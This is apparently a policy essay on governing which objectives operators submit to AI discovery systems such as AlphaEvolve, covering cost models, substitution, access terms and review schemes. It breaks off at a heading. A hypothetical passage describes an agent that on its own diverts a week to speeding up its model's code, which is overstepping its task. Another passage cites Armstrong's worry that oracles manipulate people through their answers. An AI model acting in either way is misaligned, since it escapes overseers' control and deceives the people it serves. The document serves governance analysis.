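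The claim about size holds for many of the published results. A search devoted to one component, such as Google's matrix multiplication kernel, can save at most that component's share of training time.

The reply holds less well for a long series of searches on different components. If each successful search reduces the remaining cost of training by a fraction *s*, then after *n* of them the cost is (1 − *s*)*ⁿ* of what it was. With savings of 1% each, 69 successful searches would halve it. This would take almost six years at one success a month, or about sixteen months at one a week. Real savings would probably not stay this steady, since engineers tend to find the easy ones first, but the calculation is still a reason to consider how often searches succeed as well as how much each one saves. The reply is also weak where the evaluator measures how capable a trained model is. A better training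 method could bring a large improvement all at once, and that improvement isn't limited by one component's share of the running time.

The need for adoption works as a safeguard when those deciding whether to adopt a result are independent of the operator and have a reason to refuse. A hospital that receives a new scheduling program from an outside company can test it and turn it down. Inside an AI laboratory, the operator often wants the result in order to use it. The tests that Google's engineers ran on AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule were sensible checks against harm by behaviour. They were not designed to assess whether cheaper computing for AI would be good, and an engineer responsible for data centres would have had little reason to raise the question.

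Drexler distinguishes three roles people can play in research: taking part in the work, guiding it by setting objectives, and monitoring it so they can step in for safety. Adopting a result counts as monitoring in this sense only if the adopters consider what it will lead to. If they only confirm that it works, they are completing the research.

Publication weakens the safeguard further. Using an unpublished algorithm requires its owner's approval, but once it is public, any developer can adopt it, even if many others decline. This hardly matters for a new arrangement of spheres in 11 dimensions, which has no obvious harmful use, but it does matter for a cheaper way to train models.

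## Why might the choice of problems matter more than the domain?

Much of AI development consists of mathematics and code, so a system restricted to those domains can still work on it. This is the main reason to look at a system's objectives as well as its domain. Changing one while keeping the other fixed helps show which matters more.

### The same system with a different evaluator

Suppose an operator asks AlphaEvolve for a rule that packs items into bins, where each item has two sizes. Each candidate program takes in an item's sizes and the free space in a bin, and returns a priority for that bin. Two evaluators for this task could differ only in their test data. If one tests candidates on randomly generated items, the search produces a rule that mainly interests mathematicians and computer scientists. If the other replays records of the jobs in Google's data centres, the same search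 can produce a scheduling rule. Novikov and colleagues used an evaluator of the second kind to find Google's scheduling rule, which frees computing that Google can spend partly on AI.

The contrast is greater if the operator also replaces the seed program, which is usually necessary for the evaluator to run the candidates. AlphaEvolve contributes nothing to AI development when its task is to pack circles into a square, but it cut Gemini's training time by 1% when its task was to divide up the model's matrix multiplications and candidates were timed on real TPUs. Google Cloud advertises this flexibility by describing the Gemini result and then inviting businesses to apply "this same engine" to their own problems, such as simulating molecules for drug discovery.

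The evaluator also affects how far a search gets. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of cylinders in which each touches all the others. They used a score based on distances, which gives credit for near misses, and the search was faster and more successful than when arrangements were scored by counting the cylinders that touch. An operator with the same system and problem can therefore get much less out of the system by writing a cruder evaluator.

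### The same objective with a narrower system

Now suppose the objective is always to speed up Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel, but we use narrower and narrower systems. AlphaEvolve can work on this. FunSearch might find a short rule for dividing up the work, but it could not have timed candidates on a TPU because its evaluators had to finish within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaTensor can search for a faster multiplication algorithm, but it cannot work with a rule for dividing a large multiplication into blocks.

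AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, cannot accept the objective at all. It takes in a description of molecules, such as the sequence of a protein's building blocks, and returns a predicted three-dimensional structure. An operator has nowhere to enter a training program or a new measure of success. Here the domain limit does all the work, and it does so without a reviewer and whatever the operator's intentions. Rules against AI-advancing objectives would add almost nothing. (It might still matter which proteins people study, but for other reasons.)

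A domain limit therefore protects against AI-advancing objectives only if the interface accepts none of them. A limit to "mathematics and code" doesn't protect against them, because the interface that accepts circle packing also accepts a training kernel. An owner could tighten the limit, for example by banning evaluators that use AI chips or run for more than a few minutes. This would stop operators from timing kernels on real hardware or training large models inside the evaluator. But an operator could still score kernels with a formula that estimates their running time, and the ban would also exclude harmless scientific problems that need long simulations. A narrow limit like AlphaFold's is reliable partly because it excludes so much, including harmless problems such as circle packing.

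### A simple model of the contribution

A rough formula brings the two comparisons together. It is an illustration and makes no attempt to measure any real system. Let *C* be a discovery system's yearly contribution to AI development, measured as savings on AI computing:

*C* = Σ *Eᵢ* × *Iᵢ* × *Rᵢ* × *Sᵢ*

The sum runs over all the objectives that operators submit, and for each objective *i*:

- *Eᵢ* is the search effort, counted in searches.
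- *Iᵢ* is the expected improvement per search, as a fraction of whatever the evaluator measures.
- *Rᵢ* is the relevance to AI, meaning the fraction of that improvement that carries over to the cost of AI computing. For one component of a training run, it is the component's share of the cost.
- *Sᵢ* is the scale of use, or the yearly cost of the AI computing in which people use the result.

Google's kernel fits this fairly well. *I* is about 19%, because a 23% speedup cuts running time by that much, and *R* is roughly 5%. Multiplying the two gives the 1% saving in training time, and multiplying that by *S* gives the saving in money. For circle packing, *R* is zero, so the contribution is zero however long the search runs.

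Each control on a discovery system works mainly on one or two of these terms.

| Control | Term it mainly changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain restriction | *I* | Zero for objectives the system cannot take in |
| Refusing an objective | *E* | Zero for that objective |
| Cap on total computing | *E* | Lower in total, but the operator decides where |
| Confinement | *E* and *S* | Fewer operators, and less use if results stay inside |
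| Submission log | None directly | Helps reviewers estimate *R*, and may deter some submissions |
| Control over adoption | *S* | Zero if nobody may use the result |

*R* depends on the problem, and none of the controls changes it. Reviewers have to estimate *R*, and an operator can raise it by rewriting the evaluator.

The terms are not independent, because operators tend to spend effort where relevance and scale are high. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov of Google DeepMind describes looking for "critical pieces that can be accelerated and have as much impact as possible". An operator that chooses problems this way may make most of its contribution to AI development through a few objectives, even if it spends most of its searches on others.

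The formula is also too simple in treating every search as equally productive. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of open-source systems, each with 100 rounds of search. The best program appeared about halfway through the median run on programming-contest problems and about three-quarters of the way through the median run on mathematical problems. Shortening a search can therefore reduce the improvement by much less than a proportional share.

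### A worked example

A hypothetical operator spends $1 billion a year on AI computing and runs 100 searches. The numbers are invented, but those for the kernel are close to Google's.

| Objective | *E* | *I* | *R* | *S* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack spheres more densely | 70 | 0.5% | 0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Reduce writing in a database | 20 | 1% | 1% | $1 billion | $2 million |
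| Speed up a training kernel | 10 | 2% | 5% | $1 billion | $10 million |

The total contribution is $12 million, and the kernel accounts for 83% of it with a tenth of the searches. Restricting the system to mathematics and code changes nothing, because all three objectives qualify. If the owner refuses the kernel objective and the operator gives up on it, the contribution falls to $2 million, while the sphere packing continues as before. This is the best case for objective governance, because a single refusal removes most of the contribution to AI and leaves the other 90% of searches unaffected.

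A cap on total computing works much less well. If the operator has to halve its searches, it can drop 50 of the 70 searches on sphere packing and still save $12 million. Such a cap might even reduce work on mathematics the most.

But the operator may not give up on the kernel. Substitution means pursuing a refused objective with another tool, such as a different search system, ordinary tuning software or a team of engineers. If a share σ of the benefit comes back in this way, refusing objective *i* removes only

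(1 − σ) × *Cᵢ*,

where *Cᵢ* is that objective's contribution. With σ at 70%, the operator still saves $7 million on the kernel. The refusal removes $3 million, which is 30% of the kernel's contribution and a quarter of the total.

The operator also has ten searches to spare. Using them on sphere packing leaves the total at $9 million, while using them on the database adds $1 million if they are as productive as the earlier ones. If the operator finds another AI-advancing objective that the owner does not recognise as such, the refusal may achieve very little.

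Substitution weakens domain restriction in the same way. An engineer who wants a faster kernel but only has access to AlphaFold will also use another tool, and may recover 70% of the benefit. Substitution is therefore a reason to expect less from any control on a single system, but not a reason to restrict the domain rather than the objective.

### How much can another tool recover?

The 70% in the example is only a guess, but one way to think about such a figure is to ask how good the substitute is and how late it arrives. If the substitute reaches a fraction *q* of the original gain after a delay *d*, and the result stays useful for a time *L*, then

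σ = *q* × (1 − *d*/*L*).

Novikov and colleagues' white paper compares days of automated search on the Gemini kernel with several months of engineering work. Suppose the kernel stays useful for 15 months, and engineers would take four months longer than the search to reach 95% of the gain. Then σ is about 70%. This calculation leaves out the engineers' salaries and assumes they have time for the work.

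σ is higher in some known cases. When AlphaEvolve found the unnecessary bits in the TPU circuit, other design tools found them too, so σ was 100%. In Google's compiler project, the neural network already in use did nearly as well as the rule the search found, so refusing that objective would have left about 97% of the benefit in place.

The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Georgiev and colleagues think human experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with more traditional methods. They find that the system is best at constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too much time and effort to find. They also compared an expensive language model inside AlphaEvolve with one that cost roughly a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheaper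 model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published bound for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Both tests used AlphaEvolve's search, so they show only how replaceable the language model is. Still, they suggest that the expensive model is harder to replace on harder problems.

The search itself may be easier to replace than its results suggest. The most common kind of edit Pelleriti and colleagues recorded was adjusting a program's numerical settings, which ordinary tuning software can also do. They also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. Among open-source alternatives, *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The search may be harder to replace when the problem is improving kernels for training large models,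 because that work requires the right chips and access to the code. But the companies that have both also have engineers who can do the work by hand.

### What carries over from question-answering AI

The idea of controlling what people ask of a powerful system predates these tools. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) studied the "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. They examined various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

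One possible safeguard is to limit which questions are asked. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where the three worked, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for suggestions in a post called *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*. The idea also applies well to discovery systems. An oracle's only output is an answer, just as AlphaEvolve's is a program, and in both cases a harmless-looking output can have large effects once people use it, so it makes sense to consider the consequences before asking.

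However, Armstrong is concerned with a different danger. In a later post, *Oracle paper*, he writes that most designs would give an oracle a motive to manipulate people through the contents of its answers. He treats this as a problem in cryptography, in which Alice wants her oracle's answers without letting an eavesdropper, Eve, learn certain key information. Objective governance mainly addresses answers that are correct and honest but could advance AI development. A request for a faster training kernel might be quite safe to put to an oracle, because a timer and a correctness test can check the result and there is little room for manipulation, but its objective is to advance AI. A question about how the public would react to a new law does nothing for AI development but gives an oracle plenty of room to manipulate people. A list of questions chosen to prevent manipulation would therefore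 be a poor list for limiting contributions to AI development, and vice versa.

The number of questions also makes review difficult. A committee could perhaps debate every question put to a single oracle, but people use discovery systems by trial and error. In the study behind *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 25 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 575 hours, more than one person working full-time could do in those three months. Many of the experiments were variants of the same problem, so a reviewer could approve a problem once and allow small changes. That would save time, but a small change to an evaluator can make a result useful for AI.

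A commenter on the LessWrong post also argued that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI if nothing stops them, and that one safe oracle does not prevent this. Likewise, careful limits on one laboratory's discovery system do not stop other laboratories from pursuing the same objectives.

### Useful by-products of permitted problems

The argument for governing objectives depends on reviewers being able to tell which problems would advance AI. But solving an approved problem may have by-products that help AI development, so its *R* may be higher than it looks.

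AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a possible example. To find a way of multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, AlphaEvolve started from a standard algorithm that improves a solution in small steps, much as developers train neural networks. According to Novikov and colleagues, it then edited this algorithm over 15 rounds, changing the method for taking each step, the starting values and the measure of error, and adding random noise to help the algorithm explore. Programs for training AI models also use all of these. The objective was purely mathematical, but the code AlphaEvolve edited looks like machine learning. The benefit to AI was probably small, because some of the changes were already standard techniques (one was a switch to AdamW, a widely used training method) and others applied only to this kind of matrix problem.

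Other cases are harder to classify. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* aims at privacy, but some techniques for running encrypted computations efficiently on a TPU may also be useful for AI models. The long list of mathematical problems by Georgiev and colleagues ends with a bonus in which AlphaEvolve writes code that can call language models, with a guessing game and logic puzzles as the tasks. If the score depends on solving them, the search also selects for better ways to use a language model.

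By-products are less of a problem when making them useful requires a new objective. For example, FunSearch's work on bin packing did not by itself improve Google's data centres, because finding the scheduling rule required a new search with a new evaluator. A reviewer who missed the relevance of bin packing would have had a second chance to notice it when that search was proposed.

Training on the records of searches is more worrying, because it could make every objective relevant to AI development. Novikov and colleagues suggest distilling AlphaEvolve's performance into the next generation of language models, which means training those models to reproduce what the search achieves. They expect this to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. A record of how a search found a dense packing could help a model write better code in general. In the worked example, sphere packing gets 70 searches,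 so a relevance of only about 3% would make it contribute as much as the training kernel. Nobody knows the real figure, and it could be much lower. But refusing individual objectives wouldn't address this problem, so an owner that wants to restrict AI-advancing objectives would need a separate rule about training on its search records.

### Systems that set their own sub-problems

An operator's objective can also lead a system to work on problems the operator never mentioned, as already happens inside AlphaEvolve. For many mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues had it evolve programs that search for a construction instead of programs that build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Over time, the programs tend to shift from searching broadly to refining the constructions they are given, although nobody sets these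 as separate tasks. The language model can also write instructions for itself, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

These sub-problems barely weaken the case for governing objectives, because the operator's evaluator still determines what survives. A better search method stays in the population only if it leads to a better packing. The case would be weaker if the system could keep a useful method and apply it elsewhere, or could change the evaluator during the run, which AlphaEvolve cannot do.

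An AI assistant may have written the evaluator before the run starts. In the interface that the mathematicians used, a person describes the problem, and the assistant drafts the seed program and the evaluation code. Most participants in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gave it only a brief description. One preferred to let the assistant guess and to fix its mistakes afterwards. Another complained that asking it to change one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. The operator still starts the search and can edit everything, but may not have chosen the exact measure of success. Reviewers would therefore have to read the final evaluator, because even an honest operator's description could be incomplete.

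The scoring method may also change during the work. One participant wanted to perform a task with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible, but a simple count gave the search almost no sign of progress. The participant and the development team discussed giving partial credit for solutions that nearly worked, with a high penalty for anything missed. Such a change alters the evaluator but not the problem. It is harmless here, but it means that approval of a problem covers many possible evaluators.

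The objection is much stronger for general-purpose agents. Suppose an operator asks one to settle a mathematical conjecture as quickly as possible, and the agent decides that its language model is too slow. It might then spend a week speeding up the code that runs the model. A reviewer who approved the conjecture would have no reason to expect this. In the formula, the agent now decides how to divide *E* among the objectives. Reviewing the original objective therefore gives less control when the task is broader and the agent has more freedom.

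When an agent sets its own sub-problems, a domain limit can help, because an agent without access to the model's code or to AI chips cannot work on them. For agents that set their own sub-problems, combining the choice of problem with limits on the system works better than either alone.

### Control over adopting the results

A different objection is that, although domain limits are often too weak, the best time to intervene is after the search, when somebody decides whether to use the result. Most searches lead nowhere, so there are fewer results to review than objectives. Reviewers can also measure the improvement instead of guessing at it, and they can cover results from every source. If a company refuses to install any faster version of its training kernel, the refusal applies whether AlphaEvolve, an open-source system or an engineer found it. In the worked example, such a rule would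 remove the kernel's whole $10 million, compared with $3 million for refusing the objective. The rule would also cover by-products and self-set sub-problems if they led to a change in the kernel.

Companies already have procedures they could build on. Novikov and colleagues write that a proposed change to a TPU circuit has to pass thorough verification to confirm that the circuit still works. Adding a question about the change's effect on AI development would be technically easy.

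The rule in the example is unrealistically strict, however. AI companies are unlikely to ban all improvements to their training code, since their engineers make them constantly. A ban only on results from discovery systems would be more plausible, but it would lose the main advantage by allowing substitutes again. It would also be hard to enforce once engineers had read the new code, because they could write something similar themselves. A company would find it hard to reject a result after paying for the search and seeing exactly how much money the result would save, so refusing the search beforehand may be easier.

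Pursuing some objectives can advance AI before anyone decides whether to adopt the results. If the evaluator trains a model and measures its ability, a successful search may itself produce a more capable model. People can still decide not to release that model, but the developer will already have learned how to build it.

The owner's control also depends on who the operator is. Within its own company, the owner can control both which searches run and which results are used. It can refuse to run a search for an outside customer, but once the customer has a faster program, the owner has little practical control over where or how widely the customer runs it. With outside customers, the choice of objective may therefore be the owner's last chance to prevent a harmful use.

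## Who may submit problems now, and for what purposes?

Google now leaves the choice of objectives almost entirely to AlphaEvolve's customers. As it opened the system in stages, it published conditions that mostly concerned who the users were and whether the search would work on their problems. These conditions had little to do with what a successful result might lead to.

### From one company to any customer

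At first only Google could run AlphaEvolve. Outside mathematicians suggested problems, but Google decided which ones to try. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced plans for an early access programme for "selected academic users" and asked interested researchers to fill in a form. Google would choose the users, and the only condition on their problems was that a program had to be able to check the answer.

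Businesses got access next, when *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers on 9 December 2025. Applicants had to contact a Google Cloud representative and have a problem they could define in code and measure objectively. Google's staff could therefore ask applicants about their plans. They evidently didn't turn AI work away, because by May 2026 the payments company Klarna had used the system to speed up the training of one of its largest models.

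Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* (2025) barred customers from using such products for commercial or production purposes, or showing the output to third parties, unless Google agreed in writing. It is unclear whether these terms covered AlphaEvolve during its preview. If they did, customers would have needed the same permission to look for a better warehouse route as to look for a faster way to train a language model, since both uses are commercial.

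Google stopped deciding which individuals could use AlphaEvolve when it became generally available on 9 July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*, any licence, even a trial one, for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for organisations, gives access to AlphaEvolve. The customer's administrator then sets up an account for the service and chooses which researchers may use it. None of these steps requires anyone to explain what the search is for.

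Google Cloud (2026) gives no default access to customers who must meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, or the Defense Department's equivalent requirements. These customers still have to ask their account team for access. Because the rule is based on who the user is, it could delay a government contractor who wants to improve a hospital's rota but not a start-up that wants to train language models.

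The quotas are large enough for a search in which every evaluation trains a small model, if the customer can pay for the computing. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* allows a project to have 30 experiments active at once in each of three locations. A single experiment may produce up to 100,000 candidate programs and run for up to seven days. If an evaluator takes half an hour per candidate, the longest time Google recommends, and scores 30 candidates in parallel, it could get through about 10,000 candidates in a week.

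Customers also receive better models as Google releases them. The default was Gemini 2.5 Flash for experiments created before 30 June 2026, and from 26 October it is Gemini 4 Argon. A stronger model probably raises the expected improvement per search as much for objectives that advance AI as for any others.

In October 2026 Google promised up to 200 European researchers access to AlphaEvolve and four other scientific systems, along with $3 million in computing credits. Split equally among 200 researchers, the credits would come to $15,000 each. The offer runs through RAISE, a European Commission programme that helps scientists use AI. Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026) reported that Google had not explained how it would choose the researchers, whereas The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European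 researchers access to frontier AI models* reported that the Commission would select them independently. Universities can already buy a licence for AlphaEvolve, so for that system the credits may matter more than the permission.

### Google's invitation to work on AI

Google openly encourages customers to submit objectives that advance AI. Its general-availability announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), lists three typical tasks in its opening paragraph: designing a microchip, planning a delivery network and optimizing "a training architecture for a large AI model".

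Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* documentation suggests three requests that a customer might type into a coding assistant, which then sets up the search. The first is to make a model's code faster. The second is to evolve a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that a model learns better on some benchmark. The third is to improve a scheduling function.

The same page lists four worked examples, two of them about machine learning. The most advanced one tunes Gemma, a family of language models that Google lets developers download. It uses LoRA, which adapts a model with relatively little compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small set of added ones. AlphaEvolve searches for the training settings that most improve Gemma's function calling, which means producing correctly formatted requests to other software. Testing each candidate requires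 a training run on rented GPUs. The example is small compared with a leading laboratory's work, but a customer with a bigger model and more chips could follow the same pattern.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe work by 16 customer organisations, at least six of which were trying to improve a machine learning model or the way one runs. One was PacBio, which benefited from the improved model for correcting DNA sequencing data. The table shows the other five.

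| Customer | Objective | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | Train one of its largest models faster | Twice the throughput, with better model quality |
| WPP, advertising | Predict how well campaigns will do | Accuracy up by as much as 10% |
| Schrödinger, chemistry software | Speed up models of the forces between atoms | Training and use about 4 times as fast |
| Pebble, AI | Predict how fast GPUs will run AI models | 56% less error |
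| Coolblue, online shop | Forecast demand over 28 days | Over 5% less error |

Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. The company's engineers say it found changes to the model's structure that none of them would have attempted. Pebble's objective is the most relevant to AI in general. It concerned an Nvidia tool that companies use to decide how to set up their GPUs for running models. The tool estimated speed with a fixed correction factor of 0.8 for every workload, and AlphaEvolve replaced that factor with a formula that fits different workloads better. If other companies adopted the formula, many of them could serve language models more cheaply.

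WPP used the search to test new model designs after its researchers' manual work had produced gains of only about 1%. WPP says in *AlphaEvolve Pod* that early access gave it a "first-mover advantage" over competitors. The project also shows that an interface for code can help to influence people, because predicting an advertisement's success requires modeling how people respond to it.

Other customers' work is less directly related to AI. Substrate, a semiconductor company, sped up its simulations of how light prints circuits onto chips. Its chief executive, James Proud, praised the potential of such models "to design their future selves, all the way down to the atoms".

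All these figures come from Google or its customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* notes that the announcement contains no independent benchmarks. The size of a gain also depends on how good the old code was, as with Google's internal results.

Klarna's doubling probably contributes less to AI development than a 1% saving at a leading laboratory, which has a far larger computing bill. Most of the customers Google names are far from the frontier of language models, so even large percentage gains may do little to speed up the most capable systems. But this reflects who has chosen to use AlphaEvolve so far. The published conditions would let a well-funded AI developer submit the same kind of objective at a much larger scale, unless its contract contained a clause on competition.

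Google does have one check on the content of submissions. According to its API reference, a safety classifier examines the problem description, the starting code and the evaluation metrics, and can reject a request. Google can also block a project. The reference doesn't specify which policies the classifier enforces, so it might in principle refuse some objectives that advance AI. It is very unlikely to refuse them in general, because Google's own documentation recommends several.

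### Clauses on competing models

Contracts for AI services often contain a rule about developing AI. The March version of Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) contained a very broad one: users "may not use the Services to develop machine learning models or related technology". The rule applied to the services that referred to those terms, two years before Google announced AlphaEvolve. Taken literally, it would have ruled out the Gemma example and most of the customer projects in the table. Google has since replaced that version.

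The more common clause covers only models that compete with the provider's. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models, unless Anthropic approved. Google had a similar clause for developers who use Gemini through its API.

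These clauses protect the provider by making it a breach of contract for a rival to train its own model on the provider's output. A rival can otherwise train on the answers of a better model and gain some of its abilities without paying for the research behind them. OpenAI's business terms made the commercial purpose fairly plain by allowing customers to use output to develop models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not sell or distribute those models.

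Such a clause has three gaps as a limit on AI-advancing objectives. It doesn't restrict the provider's work on its own models. A customer such as Klarna can double the speed of its training without competing with anyone who sells language models. And the provider can waive the clause for a rival if the deal is attractive enough, because nobody else has a right to object.

It is also unclear how far the clauses cover using a provider's model to make another model cheaper to train or run, as opposed to copying the provider's model's answers. Meta's KernelEvolve can use Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 to write faster code, and Meta develops its own language models. Nvidia used Claude to speed up attention, a step that competing language models depend on. The providers either permitted this work or did not regard it as building a competing model.

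A competition clause can still have an unintended effect. If one covered AlphaEvolve and Google enforced it strictly, OpenAI could not use AlphaEvolve to improve its own models. OpenAI has other strong tools, though, and would use one of those instead. The developers the clause is most likely to exclude are also the best able to do without the system, so switching to other tools would probably undo most of the effect.

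### Services that do limit purposes

Owners and public bodies restrict what people may use some technical systems for. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold Server, for example, is a free website where researchers can use AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of proteins and other molecules. When the site opened in 2024, its terms allowed only non-commercial use and forbade people to use the predictions to train similar structure-prediction models.

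The first condition depends on the user's purpose. A university biologist and a drug company might submit the same protein sequence, but only the biologist would be within the terms. Google DeepMind cannot tell the two apart from the sequence, so it relies largely on users to follow the terms. The second condition forbids only a narrow AI-advancing objective, much like a clause against competition. It would bar users from training a rival to AlphaFold with the server, but not from designing a toxin with a predicted structure, which other rules would have to cover.

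Verified access to cyber capabilities deals with the problem that a request to find a flaw in a program may come from somebody who wants to repair it or somebody who wants to break in. A provider can't treat all such requests alike without either failing defenders or helping attackers. Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI began in early 2026, lets people verify their identity so that OpenAI's models refuse fewer of their security requests. Businesses can apply for whole teams. Verified users must still obey OpenAI's rules against stealing data or attacking systems without permission.

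The scheme therefore combines a rule about who the user is with a rule about what they use the system for. The provider treats a person's identity as evidence of their intentions, and it can hold a known person responsible afterwards. The scheme also shows that a provider can treat one kind of technical request differently from the rest when it considers the risk serious enough.

It would be hard to apply the same scheme to objectives that advance AI. In cybersecurity, a known employer and a professional record are good signs that a person is a defender. In AI development, the people with the best credentials work at the leading laboratories, where a successful search would have the greatest effect on the most capable systems. A scheme that admitted people based on technical standing and a clean record would therefore admit the operators whose objectives matter most. A useful scheme would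 have to require operators to explain what they planned to do with the result.

The committees that allocate time on public supercomputers already make similar decisions about which problems to accept. INCITE, a programme of the US Energy Department's computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne, distributes up to 60% of the time on their largest machines. Applicants describe the research problem, the method and the expected benefits. Panels of scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and specialists check whether the software can use such a large machine well. There is never enough time for everyone, so the committees have to compare purposes and turn some applicants down.

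This is the closest existing model for reviewing objectives in advance. Its advantages are that the reviewers come from outside the applicant's team and consider an explanation of the whole project rather than a single line of code. But they look for the most valuable science. INCITE accepts AI projects, and a proposal to make training large models twice as efficient could do well on scientific merit. To restrict such objectives, a committee would need instructions to count some successful results as harmful, and the expertise to recognise them.

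The process is also too slow to review a stream of small experiments. A panel that meets once a year can examine a plan for the next twelve months, but researchers who are awarded time make many of the detailed choices themselves.

### Oak Ridge and the Genesis Mission

Oak Ridge National Laboratory is an unusually clear example of many people sharing the choice of an objective. Its researchers used AlphaEvolve on Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach a billion billion calculations per second. They had early access to AlphaEvolve through the Genesis Mission, a US government effort that began in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

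The access came from an agreement between Google and the Energy Department. In *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, Kohli and Lue promised AlphaEvolve to scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories from early 2026. They recommended it partly for having made the training of its own language models more efficient. As they describe it, the agreement names fields where the tool might be useful, such as materials and energy, but doesn't limit scientists to them.

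The team at Oak Ridge wanted faster kernels for scientific software. Language models in Google's cloud wrote candidate programs, and Frontier compiled them, ran them on its AMD GPUs and checked the results against rules for numerical accuracy. The kernels used mixed precision, which saves time by using fewer digits except where the answer depends on having more. Mixed precision involves linked decisions about memory, data layout and hardware timing, with far too many combinations for a person to test.

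In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist at the laboratory, said tasks that might have taken months or even years took something like days. He also said the team had to define its goals carefully. It wrote scores that put correctness first and encouraged mixed precision, which steered the search towards solutions suited to scientific work. Experts still have to test and review the code before using it in scientific applications.

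Oak Ridge's immediate purpose was science, but AI developers also rely on mixed precision, and Frontier's GPUs can train AI models. A technique for moving data efficiently might therefore carry over to AI development. It is hard to say how much would carry over without seeing the kernels, and a reviewer who read only "scientific computing" would have no reason to ask about AI uses.

The Energy Department chooses the Genesis Mission's larger problems, and its Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, directs the mission. POWER's *The Genesis Mission* describes a portfolio of national challenges in energy, the physical sciences and national security as one of the mission's three pillars. The portfolio had 33 challenges by late 2026, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. Teams from laboratories, universities and companies propose projects that address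 these challenges and apply to the department for money.

Fewer than 6% of the proposals for that money succeeded. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reported Gil as saying that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. The department selected the first 278 projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. In a second round in October, the department gave larger awards to 12 projects that had already shown promise, including one on supercomputing software and one on designing rugged microchips.

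The department has real power over which projects it funds. It looks for projects in which AI could greatly advance science, and a panel with that aim has no obvious reason to reject a project for also advancing AI. The accounts of Oak Ridge's work also don't suggest that the department chose the kernel problem. Google provided the system under a general agreement, and the researchers decided what to optimize and how to score it.

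In this arrangement, officials choose broad challenges, panels choose projects, and a few specialists write the evaluator. A rule against objectives that advance AI could apply at any of these levels. It would be easy to enforce on the broad challenges, but too coarse there to catch a scoring function that advances AI. If the rule applied to the evaluator, enforcement would depend on the specialists, who most want the result.

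The table compares the policies by what they examine. The last column assumes that the operator tells the truth about the objective.

| Policy | What it checks | Who decides | Would it stop an AI-advancing objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic early access, planned in May 2025 | Whether Google selects the researcher | Google | Google announced no rule that would |
| Private preview, December 2025 | Whether the problem suits the search | Google | No, Klarna used it for training |
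| General release, July 2026 | Licence and account permissions | The customer's administrator | No, the documentation suggests several |
| Rule on US government security standards | The customer's legal requirements | Google | Only if it keeps the customer out |
| AlphaEvolve's safety classifier | Description, code and metrics | Google | Google does not say, but probably not in general |
| Google's terms of March 2023 | Any development of machine learning models | Google | Yes on paper, but now replaced |
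| Clauses on competing models | Whether the customer's model is a rival | The provider, which can waive them | Only for some rivals |
| AlphaFold Server terms, 2024 | Commercial use and training of similar models | Google DeepMind | Only for models like AlphaFold |
| Verified cyber access | Identity, and the use of security skills | OpenAI | No, unless it is also a cyber request |
| INCITE supercomputer time | Scientific merit and technical readiness | Review panels and computing centres | Only if the project loses on merit |
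| Genesis Mission funding | Fit with national challenges, and promise | The Energy Department | Only if the project fails to win funding |

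## Could a provider recognise a problem that advances AI?

Suppose Google decided to limit the AI-advancing objectives that its customers could submit. Its reviewers would need a rule for identifying them. Whether an objective advances AI depends on what its solution would do, but reviewers have to decide before a solution exists. The rule therefore has to rely on something they can look up or ask about at submission, such as what the customer wants to optimize, the customer's stated purpose, who would benefit, or the scale on which they would use the result.

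### Four possible rules

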